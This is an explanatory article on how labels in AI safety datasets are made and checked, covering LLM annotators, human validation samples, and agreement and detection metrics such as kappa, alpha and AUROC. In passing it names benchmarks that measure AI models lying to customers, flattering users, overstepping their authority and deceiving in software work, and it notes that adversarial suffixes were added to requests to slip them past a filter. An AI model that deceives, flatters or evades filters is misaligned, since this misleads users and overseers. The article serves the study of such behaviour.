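# How reliable are the labels in AI safety datasets? LLM annotation, human checks and the limits ambiguity sets on detection scores

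## How safety datasets get their labels

A safety dataset is a collection of texts written by or for AI systems, each with a label that marks some unsafe behaviour as present or absent. Developers use these datasets to train and compare detectors, which are filters and monitors that flag dangerous requests or harmful outputs. Researchers also use them to measure how often a model misbehaves. Crowdworkers used to supply most of the labels, but now a large language model (LLM) often assigns them and people check a sample.

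An item is whatever receives one label, usually a single prompt or response. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), it is a whole conversation between a user and an AI companion. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), it is the full record of what an agent did on a computer. An LLM reads that record, labels it safe or unsafe and identifies the offending step. An LLM that assigns labels is called an LLM annotator. One that grades another model's output is usually called a judge, which *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) treats as a special case of an LLM annotator. Judges are common. Language models score four of the five benchmarks that Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues assembled in *HELM Safety* to compare models.

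Annotators choose labels using a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used one to label hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Annotators decide whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively, and the comment counts as hostile only if both answers are yes. In an earlier pilot, annotators made one overall judgement instead, and they agreed poorly. Many codebooks are less detailed. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, note that two popular safety datasets offer safe/unsafe labels without detailed guidelines.

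The reference label is the label a detector must match to score a point, even if that label is wrong. Many papers call it "ground truth" or "gold", which implies that it is correct.

### From categories to release

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with all the usual stages. The dataset holds about 51,000 prompts and responses in 13 language settings.

GPT-5 first extracted the prohibitions from 17 regulatory sources, article by article. The team then merged them into risk categories with specific rules under each. The level of detail varies a lot by language, from 157 rules in 29 categories for Chinese to 10 rules in 6 categories for Turkish.

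An LLM then wrote requests that break a given rule and lightly edited each one to produce a harmless version. In harder versions, the unsafe requests were phrased as professional or bureaucratic enquiries, and the safe ones kept the alarming vocabulary but asked for something permitted. The team also added adversarial suffixes to some of the unsafe requests to get them past a filter. Other teams collect more items than they generate. For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) took about two thirds of their training items from real chatbot conversations and existing human-written datasets, and generated the rest around technical terms from finance, medicine and law.

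Five LLMs from five developers then labelled each item. Each model received the item, the rule that went with it, and an instruction to answer with one word: "safe", "unsafe" or "ambiguous". Checking a single rule is much easier than applying a whole codebook, which probably makes the labels more consistent. However, "safe" means only that the item does not break that rule.

The filter kept an item only if at least four of the five LLMs gave it the same label, either safe or unsafe. It therefore removed any item that two of them called ambiguous.

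Zhao and colleagues then had people check a validation sample of 1,040 items, about 2% of the dataset, made up of 20 items of each of four types in each language setting. Ten annotators judged whether each item broke the rule. They had to answer yes or no, whereas the LLMs could also answer "ambiguous". Their individual answers matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% on responses, which the team had deliberately written to be borderline. The released dataset has 31,000 training items and 20,000 test items.

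Other teams follow the same outline but differ, mainly in how they filter labels. One LLM labelled *DT-Guard* (2026), a corpus of 450,437 prompts and 361,460 responses. Items were kept immediately if the new label matched the one from the source dataset, and the rest went through rounds of voting and expert checks. *CHILLGuard* (2026) had four LLMs vote on safe or unsafe but used a single model to choose among 31 harmful subcategories, so the subcategory labels were checked less thoroughly.

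Choi and colleagues were stricter about categories. Three LLMs each chose one of 13 harms or "Unharmful", and at least two had to choose the same option. An item that all three labelled harmful was still discarded if each chose a different harm. This removed 4.8% of the items generated for the specialised domains. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) also used three LLMs, but sent 12,327 disputed items to human experts for a final decision.

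Removing disputed items from a test set affects any score later measured on it, because those items are usually the hard ones. The remaining set is easier than the traffic a detector will process in use, and a high score on it is no evidence of how well the detector handles the removed items.

### Why LLMs replaced crowdworkers

*BeaverTails* (2023) used the older method. Paid crowdworkers labelled 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs, many of them unpleasant to read, against 14 harm categories. Each pair received an average of 3.34 annotations, and the workers agreed on safe versus unsafe about 82% of the time.

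Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave ChatGPT and crowdworkers the same codebooks for labelling tweets and news articles. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The result became a standard citation for LLM labelling, but it covers only texts about politics and content moderation, with labels such as topic and stance. The accuracy figures also cover only the texts on which two trained annotators agreed. They agreed about 79% of the time, so the comparison left out about a fifth of the material, presumably the most ambiguous part.

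A few months later, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) made a practical case for labelling with an LLM. Policy experts write a policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 labels the same examples without seeing their labels, and the experts use the mismatches to find unclear wording and revise the policy. OpenAI promised more consistent labels, policy changes in hours instead of months, and less mental strain on human moderators. It also warned that a model's judgements can carry biases from training and that people should keep monitoring the results.

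Before 2025, the common view was that LLM labels were cheap, consistent and at least as good as a crowdworker's, and that a modest audit was enough to confirm this. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to label generated responses for a training set of about 87,000 items, then had people label 500 of the items as a check. GPT-4 matched the human majority 92% of the time on whether prompts were harmful, 82% on whether responses were harmful and 95% on whether responses were refusals. For the test set, they still used three human annotators per item. Calderon and colleagues note that many studies using LLM annotations never explicitly measured how well these matched human ones.

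Consistency was the weaker part of the argument, because an LLM that misapplies a rule can make the same mistake thousands of times and still produce consistent labels.

LLM labels are still much cheaper than human labels. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cents per label from GPT-5.2. They also note that LLM labelling spares workers from reading the material, helps with languages that have few qualified annotators, and lets a team revise its guidelines and relabel everything quickly. In their experiments, classifiers trained on the large LLM-labelled set did better than those trained on the smaller human-labelled one. They still conclude that people are essential as evaluators, and they scored every classifier against human labels.

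Labels from one dataset can also be reused in another. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on the WildGuard training data and had GPT-4.1 add harm categories and jailbreak strategies. They describe the additions as weakly supervised, meaning that the labels came from an automatic source. But GPT-4 had already supplied or checked many of the original WildGuard labels. Someone who downloads a dataset built on earlier datasets in this way may have no easy way to tell which labels a person has looked at.

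### Scoring a detector on one table of counts

Suppose a test set has 1,000 responses, of which 100 have the reference label "unsafe". A detector flags 120 of the 1,000. A confusion matrix sets its decisions against the reference labels:

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Detector passes | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

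There are 80 true positives, 40 false positives, 20 false negatives and 860 true negatives. Accuracy is the share of matches, 940 out of 1,000, or 0.94, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.90. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) warn that accuracy can mislead in this way when one class is rare, as unsafe behaviour usually is.

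Precision is the share of flagged items that have the unsafe label: 80/120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of unsafe-labelled items that the detector flags: 80/100, or 0.80. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight by taking the plain average of their F1 scores. Here, F1 with "safe" as the class of interest is 0.97, and averaging it with the F1 already computed for the other class gives 0.85. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes a second formula with the same name, which averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean. The two results differ only in the third decimal place on this table, but they can differ by as much as 0.5, so a paper should state which formula it used.

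Precision and F1 also depend on how common unsafe items are. If the same detector is tested on the same 100 unsafe items but with 9,900 safe items instead of 900, false positives rise from 40 to 440 at the same false positive rate. Recall stays at 0.80, but precision falls to 0.15 and F1 to 0.26.

Most detectors give each item a score and flag the items that score above a threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) uses these scores to summarise performance over every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives this interpretation for medical risk models.

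To calculate AUROC for the example, suppose the 120 flagged items had high scores. Of the 20 missed unsafe items, 15 had medium scores and 5 low; of the 860 safe items that passed, 160 had medium scores and 700 low. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one unsafe and one safe item. The unsafe item scores higher in 79,300 pairs and ties in 9,100. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (79,300 + 4,550) / 90,000, or 0.93. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) expresses AUROC equivalently as one minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at each positive item's score in turn.

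Researchers disagree about whether AUROC is suitable for rare behaviours. Liu and colleagues call it potentially deceptive there, because a large number of false alarms can still be a small fraction of a huge safe class. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* disagrees, because AUROC measures ranking and was never meant to reflect the consequences of mistakes. The second position seems right about what AUROC measures, but anyone who has to read the flagged items will also want to know the precision.

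### Three questions inside one score

An F1 of 0.73 depends on the labels as well as the detector. The score reflects 60 mismatches between the two. In each case, the detector may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the item may have no single right label.

Someone who rereads the 40 false positives with the codebook open might find that the detector was wrong in 22 of them, for example because it flagged an explanation of how to kill a Python process. In another 10, the label would be wrong because the annotator went by the innocent-looking prompt and overlooked what the response contained. Oesterling and colleagues describe this confusion between prompt and response as a known source of bad labels. The other 8 might quote abusive language to teach about it. Either label would be defensible for these, because the codebook prohibits "offensive language" without mentioning quotation.

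Correcting the 10 wrong labels raises the detector's F1 from 0.73 to 0.78. If the annotator had also happened to label the 8 unclear items "unsafe", the same detector would score 0.82.

Not all of the 940 matches are correct either. A detector and a label can both be wrong in the same way, and this is more likely when the detector was trained on labels from the same LLM. Rereading only the mismatches misses these errors. Rao and colleagues audited their human-labelled test set by inspecting the items where GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it misses any error that GPT-4 shares with the annotators.

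The causes of disagreement also need different fixes. Oesterling and colleagues recommend training and quality control where annotators misunderstood the task or did it badly, and clearer wording where the policy is ambiguous. Where annotators hold different values, they recommend deliberation about whose view should count. They concede that the last two causes overlap, because clarifying a vague rule often means taking a side. Majority vote, the usual way to settle disagreement, produces a single label whatever the cause, so the label doesn't show why annotators disagreed.

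Datasets differ in whether their labels can record ambiguity. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o and the human annotators who checked it could both label a model's output "ambiguous", and *DT-Guard* keeps a borderline class. For *AICompanionBench*, a trained annotator assigned each conversation the most probable of nine categories, so that label doesn't show whether a second category fitted nearly as well. Scoring can also discard ambiguity that a detector reports. Some guard models can answer "controversial", but Zaratiana and colleagues, like earlier work, convert such answers to the benchmark's own labels before scoring. The detector then gets credit for matching the annotator's choice, which no detector can do every time on items where careful annotators would disagree.

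## What agreement figures measure

Dataset papers usually support their labels with an agreement figure, which measures how often two or more annotators, working independently, give the same item the same label. The figure may be a plain percentage or a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement, and the same labels can score very well on one measure and poorly on another.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

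Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. A figure such as the BeaverTails crowdworkers' 82% is hard to judge alone, because two people choosing between two labels by coin toss would agree on half the items. With three equally likely labels they would agree on only a third, so codebooks with fewer categories tend to produce higher percentages. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of these measures, points out that chance agreement also rises when one label dominates. If two annotators each label a random 95% of items "safe", they will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

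Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement that chance would produce. For each label, the share of items to which the first annotator gave it is multiplied by the share to which the second did, and Pe is the sum of these products. Kappa is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below that.

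Suppose two annotators label 1,000 responses in each of two datasets and agree on 940 of them each time. Each annotator labels 500 responses unsafe in the first dataset and 50 in the second.

| | Unsafe class at 50% | Unsafe class at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 470 | 20 |
| Both say safe | 470 | 920 |
| Only the first says unsafe | 30 | 30 |
| Only the second says unsafe | 30 | 30 |
| Observed agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
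| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88 | 0.035 / 0.095 = 0.37 |

### Why a rare behaviour lowers kappa

Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement in the second dataset, so 60 disagreements remove most of the possible gain over chance. As the top row of the table shows, the second annotator agreed on 20 of the 50 responses that the first labelled unsafe (40%), compared with 470 of 500 (94%) in the balanced dataset. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare and disagreements are few, kappa is close to this share, so on skewed data it mostly measures agreement on the rare label.

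Researchers often call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and some treat it as a flaw in the coefficient. A variation on the example suggests they are partly right, because a low kappa can understate the annotators' accuracy, but it is still a reasonable warning about the labels. Suppose two annotators each mislabel 3.1% of items, independently and at random. They will agree on about 94% of items regardless of how many are truly unsafe. Kappa is 0.88 if half the items are unsafe, but 0.58 if 5% are. The annotators are equally careful in both cases, but their "unsafe" labels are much less reliable in the second. Out of 1,000 items, each annotator correctly flags about 48 unsafe ones and wrongly flags about 29 safe ones, so more than a third of the "unsafe" labels are wrong, compared with 3.1% when half the items are unsafe.

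The effect is easy to find in real datasets. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, gives agreement figures for three kinds of label on the same 1,440 responses:

| Label | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 85.8% | 0.71 |
| Refusal or not | 90.8% | 0.67 |
| Variety of Arabic (six classes) | 98.1% | 0.42 |

The two measures rank the labels in opposite orders. Nearly all the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic, so the annotators had few chances to show that they could recognise the other varieties.

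Kappa can even fall below zero while annotators agree on almost everything. If two annotators each flag 30 of 1,000 items, with none in common, they still agree on 94% of the items, but kappa is −0.03. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports near-zero and negative kappas between LLM judges and humans for some violations that coding agents rarely commit, and attributes them largely to this effect. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because judge and human still flagged hardly any of the same cases. The disagreements also clustered in runs with very long logs, where the judges may have lost track of what the agent had done.

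Kappa becomes uninformative when every item has the same consensus label. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) used five LLM judges to sort prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. In one source collection, all 320 prompts received the consensus label "code", with average agreement of 0.989. The paper flags this problem with kappa and recommends raw agreement instead. But raw agreement on such a collection can't show whether the judges would recognise a request for knowledge.

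Other coefficients avoid the drop by defining chance agreement differently. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) treats all labels as equally likely. Gwet's AC1 uses a chance baseline that shrinks as one label becomes rarer. In the 5% example, PABAK is 0.88 and AC1 is 0.93. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes the dispute over AC1. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend it for skewed labels and small samples because in simulations it often varied less between samples than kappa did. Vach and Gerke reply that switching to AC1 changes the quantity being estimated and does not repair kappa. Their objection matters for safety data because, in the example, AC1 is 0.93 even though the two annotators each flagged 50 responses and agreed on only 20 of them.

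*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside two chance-corrected coefficients, so that readers can distinguish inconsistent judging from the effect of skewed labels. For a rare behaviour, the four counts used to calculate these figures would be even more informative.

### More annotators, missing labels and graded scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two annotators say "unsafe" and one says "safe", one pair out of three agrees, so the item scores 0.33. The average over all items is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the labels given. The kappa formula then applies as before.

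Fleiss' kappa differs slightly from Cohen's because it pools the annotators' flagging rates, which Cohen's keeps separate. Suppose one annotator flags 80 of 1,000 items and the other flags 20, all of them among the 80. They agree on 940 items, as before. Cohen's kappa is 0.38 and the pooled version is 0.37, so the unequal flagging rates raise Cohen's coefficient slightly. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled version for testing whether other annotators with the same codebook would reproduce the labels. They see Cohen's version as evidence of how far to trust the items on which two particular annotators agree. In practice, the two coefficients rarely differ enough to matter.

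The standard form of Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels on every item. In *Code as a Weapon*, some judges refused to label some prompts, so the coefficient covers only 6,552 of the 6,675. Krippendorff's alpha allows gaps. It also allows any number of annotators, and it starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, so Do is 0.40. Their 20 labels are fourteen 0s and six 1s. De is the probability that two of these labels drawn at random differ, which is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.10, which means that 60% agreement is barely better than chance in this example.

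These versions count any mismatch as a full disagreement. That is harsh if the labels form a scale, where a score of 2 is closer to 3 than a score of 0 is. Weighted kappa gives each pair of labels a weight that grows with the distance between them, then compares observed with expected disagreement as alpha does, and alpha can also use distances. Linear weights are proportional to the number of steps between the labels, and quadratic weights are proportional to its square.

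| Coefficient | Annotators | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered labels, with both annotators labelling every item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | Unordered labels, with equally many labels per item |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Some disagreements are more serious than others |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Missing labels, or labels on any type of scale |

### Near misses

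The choice of distance can change the result considerably. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers give values from 1 to 5 to twelve items, with some values missing. For these same labels, alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

In *IndicSafe*, bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of the safety labels that GPT-4o had given to model outputs in 12 South Asian languages. Kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators averaged 0.64 across prompt categories. Giving partial credit for near misses raised it to 0.67, which the paper interprets as a sign that many disagreements were borderline cases rather than failures by GPT-4o. The evidence for this is weak. Weighting requires ordered labels, and the paper used the order unsafe, ambiguous, refusal, safe, while acknowledging that the labels are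 not strictly ordinal. A refusal is a type of response rather than a degree of safety. The gain was also uneven. With quadratic weights, kappa rose from 0.59 to 0.71 for misinformation but fell from 0.66 to 0.61 for hate speech. A fall means that the disagreements were further apart on the scale than would be expected by chance. Of the nine categories, only misinformation and the deliberately tricky prompts showed gains distinguishable from zero, given the confidence intervals.

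Some teams report how often scores fall within one point of each other instead of an agreement coefficient. In *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), people scored runs by tool-using agents from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for the safety of the agents' actions. When different people scored the same run, their helpfulness scores matched exactly in 49.6% of cases and came within one point in 68.2%. Two people picking scores uniformly at random would come within one point 62.5% of the time. Nearly a third of the helpfulness comparisons differed by two or three points, so many of the disagreements were large. For the safety scores, exact agreement was 91.5% and within-one agreement was 91.7%, so the few disagreements were almost always by at least two points.

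Yang and colleagues also count adjacent scores as agreement when they compare people with their LLM judge, because the difference often reflects how severely someone grades rather than a different decision. This is reasonable for scores of 2 and 3. However, a run passes the benchmark if it scores 2 or more, so scores of 1 and 2 count as agreement even though they give opposite results. Agreement on pass or fail would be more relevant to anyone using the benchmark's scores.

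Weighting kappa does not remove the prevalence effect either. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automatic extraction of legal reasoning, ratings for the form of case summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart. But weighted kappa was −0.11, because most ratings had the same value.

### What counts as a good kappa

Many papers describe their kappas in words taken from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

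| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

These bands are conventions. Landis and Koch introduced them to discuss one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from patient records, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Standards in content analysis are stricter. Artstein and Poesio report that content analysts generally want values above 0.8 and allow only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (Wen, Ogot and colleagues, 2026) reports an average kappa of 0.68 between two people who labeled fraud reports for manipulation tactics, and describes it as substantial. By the standards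 of content analysis, that value is near the bottom of the tentative range.

The bands also don't account for prevalence. In the worked example, the two annotators disagreed 60 times on each dataset, but their agreement was "almost perfect" on one and "fair" on the other.

In a small sample, a few items can also change kappa substantially. If two annotators each flag 10 of 200 items and agree on 4 of those flags, kappa is 0.37. If they agree on 6, it is 0.58, so two items move agreement from "fair" to "moderate". Wen and colleagues had this problem in their sample of 228 reports, where the two tactics with the lowest agreement (kappas of 0.48 and 0.49) each had fewer than 30 positive cases. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. *SalamahBench* gives one of 0.68 to 0.75 for its safe-or-unsafe labels.

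### Agreement is not correctness

None of these calculations compares the labels with the correct answers, so when two annotators make the same mistake, it counts as agreement and raises kappa. Artstein and Poesio compare such annotators to two witnesses who share a prejudice. Agreement shows that people can apply a codebook in the same way. Labels need this to mean anything, but the annotators may all be applying the codebook wrongly.

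Teams can also raise agreement without improving the codebook. Annotators agree more if they discuss hard items before labelling them. Experts who have worked together for years also agree more, because they already know what the researchers are looking for. In both cases, the agreement figure is weak evidence that a new annotator with only the written rules would produce the same labels.

*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) examines how clean a benchmark is when a team keeps only the items on which its annotators agreed. It divides items into easy ones, on which everyone agrees, and hard ones, on which each annotator's label is in effect a coin toss. Some hard items end up in the agreed set because annotators chose the same label by chance.

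Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with both labels equally common, which gives a kappa of 0.80. If they always agree on easy items and guess at random on hard ones, all 100 disagreements are hard items. Random guesses between two labels match as often as they differ, so about 100 of the 900 agreements are probably hard items too, and about 11% of the agreed set is noise. Allowing for chance variation, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman put the upper limit on this share at 13.8%, with 95% confidence. To keep that limit to 5%, the annotators could disagree on only 33 items, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93.

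If five annotators agree unanimously on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa would most likely be about 0.64, which many researchers would consider too low. But five annotators guessing at random between two labels would all agree on only one item in 16, so few hard items end up among the 660, and the noise in that subset stays within 5%. High overall agreement is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a reliable benchmark subset. Reliability also depends on how many annotators had to agree on each item.

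The noise also makes detectors harder to compare. If 125 of the 900 agreed items really have random labels, two equally good detectors could differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percentage points, by luck. That is a cautious bound; the usual normal approximation gives about 16 answers, or 1.8 points. Either way, a one-point lead on such a set does not establish that one detector is better.

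These figures depend on a simple model, as Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge. Earlier work on metaphor gives some evidence for the coin tosses, because annotators who returned to their own labels after four to eight weeks withdrew some of them. But the worked figures assume a fair coin. If annotators lean towards "safe" on hard items, more of those items will end up in the agreed set. The model also assumes that nobody mislabels an easy item, so an item that every annotator gets wrong for the same reason counts as easy and goes into the benchmark with the wrong label.

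## Checking LLM labels on a human-labelled sample

Research teams usually check an LLM's labels by comparing them with human labels on a validation sample. How strongly agreement supports the LLM's reliability depends on how the team drew the sample, how large it was, who labelled it, what the labellers saw and how the team settled disputes. It also depends on whether anyone could still change the LLM's prompt afterwards.

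These choices vary widely across recent safety papers. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether AI agents stayed within their authority during simulated tasks. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether chatbot replies broke rules against behaviour such as flattery or hiding that the speaker is an AI. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label responses as truthful or deceptive, and checked it on the DolusChat dataset. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, where a judge decides whether a customer-service agent lied to a customer. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) covers deceptive answers from models doing software work.

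| Check | Items | Annotators | Blind to the LLM's label | Human–human agreement | Human–LLM agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 160 | Two per item | Yes | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues (BabelSafe) | 1,040 | Ten per item | Yes | Not reported | 81.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, first check | 90 | Two per item | Labelled independently | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 |
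| Huang and colleagues, second check | 180 | Two per item | Labelled independently | 86.7%, kappa 0.73 | 82.2%, kappa 0.65 |
| KnownLieBench | 60 | Two per item | Yes | Not reported | 92.8%, kappa 0.82 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 50 | One | Yes | Not possible | 86%, kappa 0.72 |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench* | 100 | Two, plus a third for disputes | Labelled independently | 91% | 94% |

The figures in the last column are not all comparable. Those for KnownLieBench and *SWE-DeceptionBench* measure agreement with a label that people had agreed on. The others measure agreement with individual annotators, which is harder to achieve because individuals make mistakes.

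### Which items to check

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, so agreement on the sample estimates agreement on the whole dataset. In a stratified sample, the team draws a set number of items from each group, which guarantees that small groups appear. To estimate overall agreement, the team then has to weight each group's result by its share of the dataset. Zhao and colleagues drew equally from four types of item, and their 81.6% agreement is the plain average of 88.1% for simple queries, 82.8% for each of two harder kinds of query and 72.6% for responses. If responses made up half of a dataset and the other three types split the rest equally, the same results would give 78.6%.

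Stratifying the sample can expose a weak category that pooled figures hide. After their first check, Huang and colleagues ran a second with 20 items for each of nine rules. Claude Opus 4.6 matched people 82.2% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time on flattery, where two people agreed with each other on 90% of items. On tactics that prolong a conversation, GPT-5.4 matched people only 57.5% of the time, while people matched each other 95% of the time.

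A sample can also come from the wrong population. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked GPT-4o on ready-made responses from DolusChat, then used it to grade new responses from models they had trained. If the deception in the new responses is subtler, the 86% may not apply to them. For *AICompanionBench*, three LLMs screened 43,851 conversations, and 35,185 were left out of human review because at most one model had flagged them. The annotator therefore could not find anything the models had missed in those conversations.

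Missed cases are hard to find even in a well-designed sample. Suppose an LLM flags 500 of 10,000 items as unsafe, and people confirm 450 of them. They also read 250 of the 9,500 unflagged items and find nothing unsafe. At 95% confidence, up to 1.2% of the unflagged items, or about 113, could still be unsafe. If 113 were unsafe, the LLM would have found only 450 of 563 unsafe items, a recall of 80%.

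Some teams have humans review every item instead of a sample. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts in LLM deception labelled both the reasoning and the response in all 600 scenarios. Humans also audited all of ATBench, a collection of agent records. This is practical for hundreds of items but rarely for hundreds of thousands.

### What 50 or 500 items can establish

Hollinsworth and colleagues report 86% agreement, with an interval from 76% to 94%. They computed the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples of 50 from the original 50, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the agreement varies. They note that the 91% agreement found in an earlier study falls within this interval. But 77% would too, so their result does little to confirm the earlier one.

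The Wilson formula, a standard 95% interval for a proportion, gives similar results and makes it easy to compare sample sizes. Suppose people match the LLM on 86% of a random sample, and one category of unsafe behaviour holds 5% of the dataset:

| | 50 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for overall agreement | 74% to 93% | 83% to 89% |
| Expected items from the 5% category | 2.5 | 25 |
| Example result in that category | 3 of 3 match | 22 of 25 match |
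| Interval for agreement in that category | 44% to 100% | 70% to 96% |

A sample of 50 items is enough to show that an LLM is not labelling at random, or to catch a badly broken prompt. It is too small to tell a good annotator from a mediocre one, and there is an 8% chance that it contains nothing from the rare category. A sample of 500 gives a useful overall agreement figure but includes too few items from the rare category to measure agreement there precisely. Measuring that to within about five points either way takes around 185 items from the category, and a random sample would need about 3,700 items to include that many.

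Stratifying helps, though 20 items per category is still very few. For a 70% match on 20 items, the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85%. Huang and colleagues compared the LLM's label for each item with two annotators' labels, so their flattery result rests on 40 comparisons. It is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, but less precise than a result from 40 separate items. If the LLM misreads one reply, both annotators will probably disagree with it, and one mistake will count twice. The same caution applies to the ten annotations per item in BabelSafe. Extra annotators make the human labels more reliable, but testing the LLM on a wider variety of replies requires more items.

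### Who labels, and how many people

With a single annotator, nobody can tell whether a mismatch is the LLM's mistake or the person's. Adding a second annotator shows how often people agree with each other, which gives a baseline for the LLM. Jia and colleagues found that two people agreed on 80.0% of records and that the LLM judge matched individual people 78.1% of the time, which looks almost as good.

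The 78.1% figure includes 32 records on which the two people disagreed. The judge was bound to match exactly one of them each time, so these records contribute a 50% match rate whatever the judge does. The two people agreed on the other 128 records, and the judge matched them on 109 and contradicted both on 19. Those 19 records, 12% of the sample, are the strongest candidates for wrong labels. Jia and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to borderline cases. They may be right, and a mismatch need not be anyone's error where more than one label is defensible, but agreement figures can't show whether the cases were borderline.

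More annotators help separate individual mistakes from persistent disagreement. On BabelSafe's borderline responses, individual annotators matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time, and the majority of ten annotators matched it on 82.7% of items, counting ties as failures. If each annotator had independently had a 72.6% chance of matching each label, the majority would have matched on about 89% of items. The shortfall suggests that mismatches were concentrated on particular responses, which most annotators read differently from the LLMs. Either those labels are wrong or the annotators misread the rule in the same way.

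Expertise helps to decide between these explanations, but teams do not always use experts to label the data. Zhao and colleagues hired legal professionals at $30 an hour to check that the rules reflected the regulations. For the labels, they hired native speakers at $12 an hour and told them that no prior expertise was required. When a lay majority and five LLMs disagree about whether a bureaucratic-sounding request breaks the EU AI Act, it isn't clear who is right. Experts can also disagree with each other. In *DECOR*, the two experts had kappas above 0.80 in most domains but only 0.55 on responses about education.

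### Settling disagreements

To get one human label per item, teams either have the annotators discuss their disagreements, as in *DECOR*, or have a third person settle them, as in *SWE-DeceptionBench*. Both methods are reasonable, but they change what the LLM's score should be compared with.

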